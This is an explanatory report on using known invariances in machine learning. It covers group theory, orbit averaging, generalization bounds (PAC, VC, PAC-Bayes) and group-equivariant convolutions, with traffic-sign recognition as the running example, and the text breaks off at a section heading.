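# Using known invariances in the design and inference of machine-learning systems

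## What is an invariance, and why does it count as prior knowledge?

A function has an invariance when its output stays the same under a specified change to its input. In machine learning, the function may be the correct labelling of the data or the trained model that should reproduce that labelling. A designer often knows before training which changes should not affect the output. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its chemical properties, and reordering a list of particles does not change the system it describes. Most of the research concerns images, because two photographs of the same object almost never match pixel for pixel.

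A road-sign classifier receives a small photograph of a sign and returns its type. Researchers often train such classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of about 51,800 photographs in 43 classes. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) points out that road signs are a convenient case because they are flat and follow a published standard, so pictures of one sign differ mainly in angle, brightness and shade. A shift of a few pixels, a slight tilt or a darker sky should not change the answer. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) added training pictures with rotations from a 20-degree range and with shifts and zooms of up to 20% of the image. The classifier in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) also trained on brighter and darker copies.

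A mirror flip can change the meaning of a traffic sign. *DARTS* (2018), a paper on attacks against sign recognizers, notes that flipping leaves "no entry" unchanged but turns "turn right" into "turn left". When *CURE-TSR* (2017) retrained its benchmark algorithms with flipped copies, average accuracy fell by more than 6.5%. One retrained model had learned two crossing diagonals where training on unflipped data had produced one, and the extra diagonal is the difference between "no parking" and "no stopping". *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of symmetry in neural networks, contrasts signs with microscope slides of tissue, for which the same flip is a valid invariance because a sample can lie either way up under the lens. Whether an invariance holds depends on the task, so stating it correctly requires understanding the task.

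### Groups, orbits and two definitions

A transformation g is a rule that maps each input x to an input gx. For example, a square picture can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing, any two of these rotations in succession equal one of the four, and each can be undone by one of the four. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the identity, every composition of its members and the inverse of each member. The size of a group G is written |G|, which is 4 for these rotations.

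The orbit of an input consists of all the versions of it that the group produces. For a picture of four pixels, with brightness 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, clockwise quarter turns give this orbit:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 2 | 3 1 | 4 3 | 2 4 |
| Bottom row | 3 4 | 4 2 | 2 1 | 1 3 |
| Sum of the pixels | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Top-left pixel | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
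| Place of the brightest pixel | bottom right | bottom left | top left | top right |

The sum is the same across the orbit, so it is invariant. A function f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x. An invariant function therefore maps every input in an orbit to the same value (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025, *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*).

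The position of the brightest pixel changes along with the picture. When the input is turned clockwise, the brightest pixel moves clockwise to the next corner. This property is called equivariance and is written f(gx) = g′f(x), where g′ is the change in the output that corresponds to g. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the output unchanged. Older textbooks can mislead because signal processing uses "shift-invariant" for systems whose output shifts with the input, which this report calls equivariant.

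A traffic-sign classifier should be invariant to shifts. If a photograph of a stop sign is shifted ten pixels to the right, the label should still be "stop". A detector also returns a box around the sign, and the box has to move ten pixels too. The detector's label should therefore be invariant and its box equivariant, meaning that the box shifts with the picture. Segmentation assigns a class to each pixel, so its output mask also has to be equivariant.

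Orbit averaging makes an invariant function out of any function. The designer runs f on every member of the orbit and takes the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), with the sum over all g in G.

Replacing x with a rotated copy only reorders the terms in the sum, so the mean stays the same. For an infinite group, such as all rotations, an integral replaces the sum. Chen, Dobriban and Lee use this averaging to explain why training on transformed copies helps (*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, 2019).

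The choice of f determines how much information the orbit average keeps. If f returns the top-left pixel, the average is (1 + 3 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2.5, the mean brightness of the picture. *Geometric Deep Learning* contains a short proof that a linear invariant can depend on the input only through the input's average over the group. For shifts of a photograph, only the average colour would remain. Non-linear functions can keep more. If f multiplies the two top pixels, the orbit average is (2 + 3 + 12 + 8)/4 = 6.25. Swapping the 2 and the 4 in the original picture changes this result to 5.25 but leaves the mean brightness the same.

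### Exact groups, approximate ones and changes that form no group

Quarter turns are exact on a pixel grid, because every pixel lands on the place of another and no brightness value is lost. After a 45-degree turn, most pixel centres fall between grid points, so the software has to interpolate, estimating each new pixel from its neighbours. The corners of a square picture, about 17% of its area, also move out of the frame, and the software must fill in the new corners. Turning the result back by 45 degrees does not restore the original, so the operation has no exact inverse. Strictly speaking, rotations by arbitrary angles therefore form a group only on an ideal, continuous and unbounded image.

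Shifts have the same problem at the edges, unless pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. Brightness changes have it too, because once brightening has pushed two different pale pixels to the maximum value, later darkening can't restore the difference between them.

There is also a difficulty with the word "slight". Two tilts of 15 degrees make one of 30, so the tilts within a fixed range do not form a group even on an ideal image. The sign recognizer should ignore a small tilt, but an arrow that points right will point up after a quarter turn. *Geometric Deep Learning* deals with small deformations by replacing the equation with a bound:

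‖f(τx) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · c(τ) · ‖x‖

Here τ is the deformation, C is a constant, and c(τ) measures how far τ lies from the exact group and equals 0 when τ belongs to the group. The output may therefore change slightly when the deformation is small, but must not change under an exact symmetry.

Chen and colleagues use "approximate invariance" in a different sense, to describe data in which transformed examples are about as probable as the originals. A transformation can preserve an example's label but make the example much less probable. An upside-down stop sign is still a stop sign, but a camera in a car will hardly ever record one.

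Some changes that a recognizer should tolerate don't belong to any group of image transformations. A branch in front of a sign hides part of it, and no inverse can restore that part because many different signs could lie behind the branch. A change of viewpoint depends on the scene in three dimensions and can reveal surfaces that the first photograph does not contain. A flat sign is again the easy case, because a new viewpoint changes its image by a perspective distortion that a program can compute. The houses behind it shift differently in the image, and for a deformable object it is very hard to write down which transformations preserve its identity. The exact theory therefore covers only some of the changes in a photograph that leave an object's identity the same.

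### Why a finite sample is not enough

A learning algorithm takes a training sample, a finite list of labelled inputs. It then picks one function from a hypothesis space, the set of functions it can choose from. When we fit a straight line to points, the hypothesis space is the set of all lines. A neural network's architecture determines its hypothesis space. The best function in a larger space is better, but Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein note that it is also harder to find.

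The designer wants a low generalization error, which is the error rate on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A low error on the training sample does not guarantee this. For example, a program could store the 39,209 training pictures of the German benchmark with their labels, return the stored label for any picture it has stored, and guess on all others. It would make no mistakes on the training sample but would be nearly useless on the road. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a function matches chance features of the sample that do not recur in new data.

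Many functions agree on the training sample and disagree elsewhere, so something other than the sample has to decide between them. In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer made this precise in what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal has three features (temperature, colour and smell) with two values each, so there are eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is tasty or not. If the learner has tried six kinds, there are four possible labellings of the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the four makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make exactly one right. Averaged over the four labellings, the error on the untried kinds is therefore 1/2 for every learning algorithm, the same as for a coin toss.

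If the learner knows that temperature makes no difference to taste, it can label both untried bowls correctly, because each differs from some tried bowl only in temperature. The error drops to 0. This invariance also reduces the possible labellings of all eight kinds from 256 to 16, because the bowls now come in four pairs with one label each. Knowing that smell makes no difference would have helped much less. The two untried bowls differ from each other only in smell, so they would have to share a label, but no tried bowl determines which label it is, and the average error would stay at 1/2. An invariance lets the learner infer the label of a whole orbit only if the sample contains at least one member of that orbit.

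Researchers disagree about how much the theorems matter for real tasks. The average of 1/2 comes from treating every labelling as equally likely, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept a weaker conclusion, that an algorithm that works from data alone must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference among functions that fit the data equally well. For example, most people continue 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, though infinitely many rules fit those four numbers. A bias also has to suit the task. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the performance of any supervised learning algorithm depends on an inner product between two vectors indexed by all possible target functions, which roughly measures how well the algorithm's preferences match the problems it is given.

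Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) extend this objection in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Nearly all the labellings in Wolpert's average are patternless, whereas real data sets compress well, so they argue that a general preference for simple functions works across very different fields. As evidence, they rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and used them to train convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still generalized, although the tables have no spatial structure. This result weakens one common argument for tailor-made designs. The theorems show that a learner needs some assumption, but not that the assumption must be an invariance, and only measurement can show whether a particular invariance helps beyond the preference for simplicity that networks already have.

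### Other kinds of prior knowledge

Prior knowledge is everything the designer knows about the task beyond the training sample. It includes physical laws. For example, a model that predicts the next frames of a video should not let a car pass through a wall. It also includes constraints on the answer. The road-sign standard fixes shapes, sizes and meanings, so a recognizer that reports a triangular German speed limit has made a mistake. Some prior knowledge is vaguer, such as knowing that similar inputs usually have similar labels, or that one class is much rarer on the road than in the sample. *Knowledge as Invariance* (Sagel, Sahu et al., 2020) describes a field called informed machine learning, which uses such knowledge through extra training data, penalty terms, the choice of a model's settings or a filter on its outputs.

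An invariance is unusual among these because it requires two answers to agree without specifying what they should be, so a designer can check it on an unlabelled photograph as long as a program can produce the transformed copy. The same knowledge can therefore be used during design and while the finished model is running. Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* proposes both uses and places the check for known invariances next to a check for violations of physical law.

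Sagel and colleagues use the word more broadly. They also say a classifier has an invariance if it tells cows from camels without relying on the meadow or sand behind the animal. That use is reasonable, but nobody can write "a different background" as a formula, as they can a rotation. Discovering such an invariance from data is a different problem from designing a model around one that can be stated in advance.

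Condurache argues that invariances a designer can state in advance lower a model's effective capacity, meaning the range of functions the model can reach in practice, given its architecture, training method and data. On this account, lower effective capacity improves generalization, and better generalization supports a safety argument, which is a structured case linking evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

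## How does a known invariance reduce effective capacity?

Condurache's argument rests on statistical learning theory, which bounds the error of a learned function on new data. Its simplest theorem relates this generalization error to the number of training examples and the size of the hypothesis space. An invariance makes that space smaller, as in the oatmeal example.

### The bound for a finite hypothesis space

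Suppose a learner receives m training examples, all independent draws from one distribution. It picks a function that labels all m correctly from a finite hypothesis space H, which contains |H| functions. Condurache bounds the generalization error in four steps:

1. Take one bad function, meaning one whose generalization error is larger than ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all m correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
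2. H contains at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of them labels the whole sample correctly is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, |H|(1 − ε)^m.
3. Because 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this sum is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of an unlucky sample, and sets |H|e^(−εm) = δ. Taking logarithms and solving for ε gives the bound.

error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

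This PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving it for m gives a sample complexity, the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε with that probability: m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the hypothesis space only through its logarithm, so at an error of 0.1, halving the number of functions reduces it by only about seven. An invariance reduces it substantially only because it shrinks the exponent in |H|. The proof also requires H to contain a function with no training errors, and the smaller space may not contain one if the true labels violate the invariance.

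### Infinite spaces and the word "effective"

A neural network has real-valued weights, so its hypothesis space is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. Counting only the weight settings a computer can store makes the bound finite but hardly more useful. One million 32-bit weights have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so for an error of 0.1 the formula requires about 222 million examples.

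Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the ways a set of classifiers can label inputs, rather than the classifiers themselves. The set's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each classifier accepts an input if its brightness is above some threshold. There are infinitely many such classifiers, but their VC dimension is 1. They can give a single input either label, but they can't give two inputs every combination of labels, because no threshold accepts the darker input and rejects the brighter one.

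With VC dimension d and k errors on the training sample, the bound in Condurache's paper becomes:

error ≤ 2k/m + (4/m)(d log(2em/d) + log(4/δ))

The VC dimension can also be infinite. For that case, Condurache uses the "effective" VC dimension, which depends on how well the classes separate in the training sample and, on one view, also on the training algorithm. Classes separate well when inputs of one class lie close together and far from the other classes. If a network maps every tilted copy of a stop sign to nearly the same internal values, the stop signs lie closer together and the classes become easier to separate.

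An invariance can therefore either remove functions from the hypothesis space before training or make training more likely to end in a simple function already in that space. Condurache gives no formula for the effective VC dimension. He says only that the corresponding bounds look different but depend on the same factors: the training error, the complexity of the hypothesis space, and the size and suitability of the sample.

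### Four rotations of a 3×3 image

To illustrate the bounds, consider images of 3×3 pixels, each black or white. There are 2^9 = 512 such images. Suppose the correct label never changes under rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These three rotations and the identity form a group, and Burnside's lemma gives the number of orbits as the average number of images that a member of this group leaves unchanged.

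| Rotation | Pixels that must match | Unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | none | 2^9 = 512 |
| 90° | all four corners; all four edge pixels | 2^3 = 8 |
| 180° | opposite corners; opposite edge pixels | 2^5 = 32 |
| 270° | all four corners; all four edge pixels | 2^3 = 8 |

The average is (512 + 8 + 32 + 8)/4 = 140, so there are 140 orbits. Of these, 120 contain four images, 12 contain two and 8 contain one.

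A two-class classifier without the invariance can label each of the 512 images independently, so there are 2^512 possible classifiers. An invariant classifier assigns one label to each of the 140 orbits, so there are only 2^140. The VC dimension falls from 512 to 140 because a set of images that the classifiers can label in every way can contain at most one image from each orbit. The next table gives the number of examples for an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, using natural logarithms in the VC bound.

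| | Without the invariance | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 512 | 140 | 3.7 |
| Examples, finite bound | 3,579 | 1,001 | 3.6 |
| Examples, VC bound | about 151,000 | about 41,500 | 3.6 |

Even the smallest of these sample sizes, 1,001, is larger than the number of distinct images, 512. If all images are equally likely, it takes about 3,490 draws on average to see all 512, and a program that had stored their labels would then make no mistakes. Yet the finite bound requires 3,579 draws to guarantee an error of at most 10%. The bound is loose because it adds up the probabilities of all bad functions as if no two could fit the same sample, and because it must hold for every distribution of images.

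The same storing program gives a more realistic figure. After about 1,180 draws, 10% of the images remain unseen on average. If the program stores one label per orbit, it needs about 320 draws to reach the same level. The ratio is again 3.7, close to |G| = 4. The absolute numbers in this example differ by a factor of more than 100 depending on the method, but the relative saving hardly changes.

### When does a smaller space mean a smaller error?

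Comparing two upper bounds does not prove that the invariant model has the lower error. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) points out that a smaller VC dimension guarantees an advantage on some distribution, but that distribution may not occur in practice. On many common distributions, ordinary training might find a nearly invariant function even when invariance is not built into the model. The paper therefore calculates the difference in test error directly.

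Their method splits any predictor f into its orbit average f̄ and a remainder f⊥ = f − f̄, which averages to zero over every orbit. Suppose the target is invariant, the noise in the labels has mean zero and does not depend on the input, and the group leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The product of f⊥ with any invariant function then has mean zero, because the invariant function is constant along an orbit while f⊥ cancels out. When we expand the squared error, the cross term vanishes and leaves:

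(test error of f) − (test error of f̄) = mean of f⊥(x)²

The gain is positive unless f is already invariant. For the 2×2 pictures of the previous section, let f return the top-left pixel, so that f̄ returns the mean brightness. If the four pixels vary independently with variance 1, the mean of f⊥(x)² is 3/4, so averaging lowers the expected squared error by 3/4 for any invariant target.

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate how large the gain is on average after training. With d input variables that follow independent normal distributions, noise variance σ² and n > d + 1 examples, the expected gain is:

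σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

Here dim A is the number of independent directions, among all linear functions, that averaging removes. A linear function of a 3×3 picture has nine weights. An invariant one has three distinct weights, for the centre, the corners and the edge pixels, so dim A = 6. With 20 examples, ordinary least squares loses 0.9σ² through errors in its nine weights, and the gain from averaging is 0.6σ², two thirds of that loss. With 100 examples, the gain is still two thirds of the loss, but only 0.07σ².

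The size of the group does not appear in the formula. All 362,880 ways of rearranging nine pixels give dim A = 8, compared with 6 for the four rotations. When there are fewer examples than weights, averaging helps even without noise. When the number of examples is close to the number of weights, the gain has no upper limit, because the error of ordinary least squares grows without bound there.

Group size returns in Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, with a penalty on functions that vary sharply. The authors prove that the error above the unavoidable noise is proportional to:

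(σ² · V / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

V is the volume of the space of orbits, d is its dimension, and s is the number of derivatives the target function has. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate.

A finite group divides the volume by |G|, so n examples have the same effect as n·|G| examples without the invariance. The saving in the 3×3 case was slightly below 4 because 32 of the 512 images match a rotated copy of themselves. In a continuous space, such symmetric inputs take up no volume, so the factor is exactly |G|. The error falls by a smaller factor, which depends on the exponent. On the surface of a sphere with s = 2, the exponent is 2/3, so a group of four elements lowers the error by a factor of 4^(2/3), or about 2.5.

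A continuous group also lowers the dimension. If the target on a sphere does not change under rotation about the vertical axis, it depends only on latitude, so d drops from 2 to 1 and the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 18 times as many examples instead of 32. This gain grows with the accuracy required, whereas the gain from a finite group is a fixed factor.

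These rates don't apply well to photographs. If pictures of 28×28 pixels filled a space of 784 dimensions and the target had two derivatives, the exponent would be about 0.005, and quadrupling the effective sample would lower the error by less than 1%. Real photographs occupy a much smaller part of that space, but a designer doesn't know the dimension of that part. Tahmasebi and Jegelka argue that their results are relevant to neural networks because some very wide networks behave like kernel methods, but ordinary networks may not behave that way.

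Yang and Zhu (2025) study two-layer networks in *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions*. A Barron function is one that such a network can represent with infinitely many neurons and weights that are not too large on average. With m neurons, the squared error of the best approximation is at most a constant times δ_G/m. The factor δ_G equals 1 for an ordinary network and can be smaller for one that averages each neuron over the group.

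How far δ_G falls below 1 depends on how much the rotated copies of a neuron overlap. Suppose the inputs x = (x₁, x₂) lie in the square from −1 to 1, and a neuron responds only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The neuron is active in one corner of the square, and its three rotated copies are active in the other corners. Averaging makes the response four times weaker but spreads it over four times the area, so its mean square falls to a quarter and δ_G is about 1/|G|. If the neuron responds over most of the square, the copies overlap and δ_G stays near 1, so there is almost no gain.

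This gain is in how well a network of a given width can approximate the target. In Yang and Zhu's theorem, the error from having a finite sample does not improve, and their upper bound on capacity is the same for invariant networks as for ordinary ones. They expect stronger assumptions about the data to give a reduction that depends on |G|, as earlier work found in other settings. Without such assumptions, their result supports building in the invariance but gives no evidence that doing so lowers capacity.

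### Larger groups can have larger VC dimensions

*VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks* (Petersen and Sepliarskaia, 2022) shows by counterexample that more invariance does not always mean less capacity. The network in the counterexample compares the image with a fixed filter at every position the group can reach. It adds a number c₁ to each result, sets negative values to zero and sums what remains. The label depends on whether this sum plus a second number, c₂, is positive. The network is exactly invariant, and c₁ and c₂ are its only trainable parameters.

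Changing c₂ moves the cut-off in a ranking of the images by their sums. Changing c₁ can alter the ranking, because each image's sum changes slope whenever another of its filter results rises above zero. A larger group gives each image more filter results, so its sum changes slope more often and more rankings may be possible. With enough rankings, the cut-off can separate the images in every possible way.

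For a group of size n, the VC dimension can therefore grow roughly like log₂ n. For example, the shifts of a 1,024×1,024 image with wrap-around edges form a group of about one million elements. For this group, Petersen and Sepliarskaia's theorems imply that some filter gives this two-parameter network a VC dimension of at least 17, and that no filter gives more than 35. For infinite groups, they describe the VC dimension as infinite. More precisely, they show that no finite limit holds for all filters, even though the network is invariant to infinitely many transformations.

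This does not contradict the 3×3 example. There, the invariant classifiers were a subset of the original ones, and a subset cannot have a larger VC dimension than the full set. Petersen and Sepliarskaia compare networks built for different groups, and the functions the larger network can compute are not a subset of those the smaller one can. They also construct their filters specifically for the proof, so the result describes a worst case. Still, it shows that the size of a network's symmetry group alone is not enough to estimate its capacity.

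### Bounds that exceed 100%

The VC bound has a more basic problem for deep networks. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that a network can reach a small training error on randomly assigned labels. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) describes this finding as the reason many researchers stopped relying on the VC dimension to explain deep learning.

If a network can fit any labels on its m training images, its VC dimension is at least m. Setting d = m and k = 0 in the VC bound gives an error of at most 4 ln(2e), or about 680%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no classifier's error can exceed 100%.

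A known invariance may not reduce effective capacity at all. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (Zhu, An and Huang, 2021) notes that no two images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, are rotated copies of each other. Rotation invariance therefore doesn't restrict how a network labels those training images, and a sufficiently flexible network with exact rotation invariance could still memorize random labels for all of them.

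Zhu and colleagues' bound has the same weakness. It depends on the sample covering number N, which is the size of the smallest subset of the training sample from which the transformations can recover the rest. For outputs between −B and B, one standard measure of the capacity of invariant models is at most 24B√(N/n), where n is the size of the training sample. This measure cannot exceed B anyway, so the bound is informative only if the transformations recover, on average, more than 576 training images from each image in the subset. Under exact rotations, each CIFAR-10 image recovers only itself, so N equals n and the bound is 24B.

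Zhu and colleagues therefore also assumed that the model is smooth, meaning that its output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. An image then counts as covered if it lies close to a transformed copy of another. They estimated covering numbers for several transformations on four datasets. Cropping had the smallest number on three of them, and changes of viewpoint had the smallest on ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects. Models trained to be invariant to transformations with smaller covering numbers also had smaller gaps between training and test error. The covering number therefore helps a designer choose among transformations, although the evidence for this is a correlation on four datasets.

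Other researchers bound the error through the size of the weights. Behboodi and Cesa do this for networks with one hidden layer that applies the same filters at every transformed position and then pools the results, for example by averaging. With m training examples, the difference between test and training loss is at most:

2bM₁M₂/√m + 4√(2 ln(4/δ)/m)

Here b limits the size of the inputs, M₁ the size of the final layer's weights, and M₂ the size of the filters. Neither the number of channels nor |G| appears. With average pooling, repeating a filter at |G| positions multiplies the size of the hidden layer's weights by √|G|, and averaging over those positions divides the size of the final layer's weights by √|G|, so the two factors cancel. For sufficiently smooth activation functions, however, a sharper analysis leaves a factor of 1/√|G|.

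Behboodi and Cesa also find that some weight-sharing schemes that respect no symmetry give similar bounds. Part of the benefit attributed to equivariance may therefore come from weight sharing. They prove a further gain for small local filters, which many symmetric networks also have. Comparing a symmetric network with an ordinary one provides little evidence about the effect of symmetry unless both share weights to a similar extent.

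### Counting bits instead of functions

PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in 1999, avoid treating every function in the hypothesis space alike. Before seeing the data, the designer assigns each function h a prior weight P(h), with all weights adding up to 1. The four-step proof still works if each function receives a share P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ. For a function with no training errors, it gives:

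error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

Equal weights give the original bound, while unequal weights make the bound depend on which function training selects. The full PAC-Bayes theory extends this to functions that make training errors and to random choices among functions.

In the 3×3 example, suppose the designer spreads half of the prior weight evenly over the invariant classifiers and the other half evenly over the rest. If training returns an invariant classifier, 1,008 examples guarantee an error of at most 0.1, compared with 1,001 when the other classifiers are excluded. If training returns a classifier that is not invariant, the guarantee requires 3,586 examples, compared with 3,579 without the preference. Preferring invariant classifiers can therefore reduce the number of examples required nearly as much as excluding the others, and it raises the number only slightly if the result is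 not invariant. Effective capacity can fall in this precise sense while the hypothesis space stays the same.

The prior also links the bound to data compression. If the designer fixes a code in advance and the trained network takes K bits to write down, its prior weight can be 2^(−K), and ln(1/P(h)) becomes K ln 2. With 50,000 training images, no training errors and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would require a description no longer than about 7,200 bits, which is less than one kilobyte. Networks with millions of weights need drastic compression to come close to that size.

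*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compresses networks by restricting the weights to a linear subspace and rounding them to a small set of values. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous and were the tightest available at the time on a variety of tasks. They showed that large models are much more compressible than researchers had known, so the number of weights is a poor guide to effective capacity.

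Lotfi and colleagues also use the bounds to study equivariance. If two networks fit the training data equally well and the one with a built-in symmetry has the shorter description, it gets the lower bound. Researchers can make this comparison for deep networks, whose functions they cannot usefully count. They must repeat it for each dataset and architecture, because the theory does not guarantee that the symmetric network will compress better.

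In their PAC-Bayes results on symmetry, Lyle and colleagues (2019, 2020) assumed a finite or compact group and a data distribution that the group leaves unchanged. The rotations of an image form a compact group, but shifts over unlimited distances do not. Road photographs don't satisfy the second assumption for rotations, because they contain hardly any upside-down signs. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) tightens existing bounds and extends them to non-compact groups and to data distributions that the group changes. This brings the theory closer to the traffic-sign case, where Elesedy and Zaidi's exact formula does not apply to large rotations.

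### What "reduces effective capacity" can mean for a deep network

An exact built-in invariance reduces a network's effective capacity because the network cannot give two members of an orbit different labels. An experiment with random labels could show this restriction. Suppose a training set contains images with no rotational symmetry, plus copies of each rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each of the four versions gets its own random label from two classes. A network invariant to these rotations must give all four versions the same label, so it can match about 69% of the labels at best, while a sufficiently flexible ordinary network could match all of them. Without the rotated copies, both networks could memorize all the labels.

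Learning an invariance from transformed training examples doesn't change a network's hypothesis space, so a claim that it reduces effective capacity is a claim about which functions training tends to select. The PAC-Bayes example makes this claim plausible, but a preference for invariant functions tightens its bound only if the selected function is invariant, which has to be measured on the trained network.

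In both cases, the claim compares a model that has an invariance with an otherwise similar model that lacks it. The invariance lowers generalization error only if the true labels respect it and the constraint does not raise training error by more than it reduces the gap between training and test error. Condurache is therefore right that a known invariance can control capacity, and the theorems for linear and kernel models show that the gain can be large, but they do not give a failure rate for a particular deep network. Even a tight bound would cover only new data from the training distribution, so a recognizer trained on daytime photographs would have no guarantee at night.

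## How is an invariance built into a network's layers?

A designer can restrict the weights of a network's layers so that the network is exactly invariant whatever values training gives the free weights. Most such designs use equivariant layers and produce the invariance only near the output. The best-known example of such a layer is the convolutional layer, which is equivariant to shifts.

### Convolution as weight sharing

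Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of inputs, usually passed through a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. *Invariant Integration for Prior-Knowledge Enhanced Deep Learning Architectures* (Rath, 2025) compares such a layer with a convolutional one, where both take a 4×4 map and return a map of the same size. The fully connected layer has 16 × 16 = 256 weights, while a convolutional layer with a 3×3 filter has 9, because it moves the same filter across the map and computes a weighted sum of the nine values under it at each position.

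Symmetry accounts for only part of this reduction. If the edges wrap around and the layer has to be equivariant to all shifts, the weight connecting an input position to an output position can depend only on the offset between them. That leaves 16 weights, one for each possible offset. Locality, the decision to ignore values more than one step away, reduces the 16 to 9. For a 32×32 image, the layer has 1,048,576 weights without either constraint, 1,024 with equivariance, and 9 with both. Behboodi and Cesa's separate gain for small local filters concerns the reduction from locality.

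The proof of shift equivariance takes one line. Let x(v) be the value at position v and ψ the filter, so that the output at position u is (x⋆ψ)(u) = Σ x(v)ψ(v − u), with the sum over all v. A shift of the image by t replaces x(v) with x(v − t). Renaming v − t as v gives:

Σ x(v − t)ψ(v − u) = Σ x(v)ψ(v − (u − t)) = (x⋆ψ)(u − t)

The new output is the old one shifted by t. Because a real image has edges, the proof holds only if they wrap around or the object stays far enough from them.

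The ReLU acts on each value separately, so shifting before or after it gives the same result. A stack of convolutions and ReLUs is therefore also equivariant. Global pooling then replaces each feature map (one filter's responses at all positions) with its maximum or mean. A shift only reorders the values in the map, so the pooled result stays the same. Many networks also drop every second position between layers, which weakens this guarantee.

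Convolutional networks go back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work in the 1970s and Yann LeCun's in the late 1980s. In 1996 Wood and Shawe-Taylor described networks in which shared weights make each layer respect a given symmetry. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) traces the general practice of stacking equivariant layers back at least to that work.

### Group convolution for quarter turns

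An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotations. A filter that responds to a light area above a dark one will not respond to the same edge after a quarter turn. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, start from a simple identity: filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way and then rotating the output. If a layer contains all four rotated copies of a filter, every response to the original image therefore reappears in one of the copies after the image turns. An ordinary network would have to learn each copy separately. Group convolution computes all four from one set of weights:

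1. The program takes a 3×3 filter with 9 weights, makes copies of it turned clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and convolves the image with each copy. This gives four feature maps, one for each orientation channel.
2. When the image turns clockwise by 90 degrees, each of the four maps turns too and also moves to the next channel. The map in the last channel moves to the first.
3. A filter in the next layer has a 3×3 slice for each orientation channel, which makes 36 weights. To produce the four copies of this filter, the program has to rotate every slice and also move it to the next channel.
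4. The ReLU acts on each value as before. If the layer adds a constant to its outputs, all four orientation channels of a filter share that constant.
5. After the last layer, the network takes the maximum over the four orientations at each position. The resulting map turns with the image, and pooling over positions makes the output invariant.

A small example shows why the channels must move in step 3. The first filter has +1 in its top row, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom row. The 3×3 image shows a light corner, with 1 in the top row and right column and 0 elsewhere. At the centre of the image, the four copies of the filter give 2, 2, −2 and −2, which the ReLU turns into 2, 2, 0 and 0.

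If the filter in the second layer uses only these four central values, with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0, its next copy should have weights 0, 1, 1 and 0, and so on. The table also shows that if the program rotates the slices but leaves them in their channels, all four copies are identical, because a slice with a single value looks the same after rotation.

| | First-layer channels | Second layer, slices moved | Second layer, slices not moved |
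|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Corner after a quarter turn | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 4, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

With the slices moved, the quarter turn shifts the four results by one channel, and the maximum stays at 4. Without this step, the maximum drops to 2, although the image shows the same corner.

The proof for any finite group has the same form as the one for shifts. A feature map now has a value f(h) for each group member h, where h combines a position and an orientation. The layer computes (f⋆ψ)(g) = Σ f(h)ψ(g⁻¹h). If a transformation u acts on the input, f(h) becomes f(u⁻¹h), and renaming u⁻¹h as h gives:

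Σ f(u⁻¹h)ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ f(h)ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h) = (f⋆ψ)(u⁻¹g)

### When to pool over orientations

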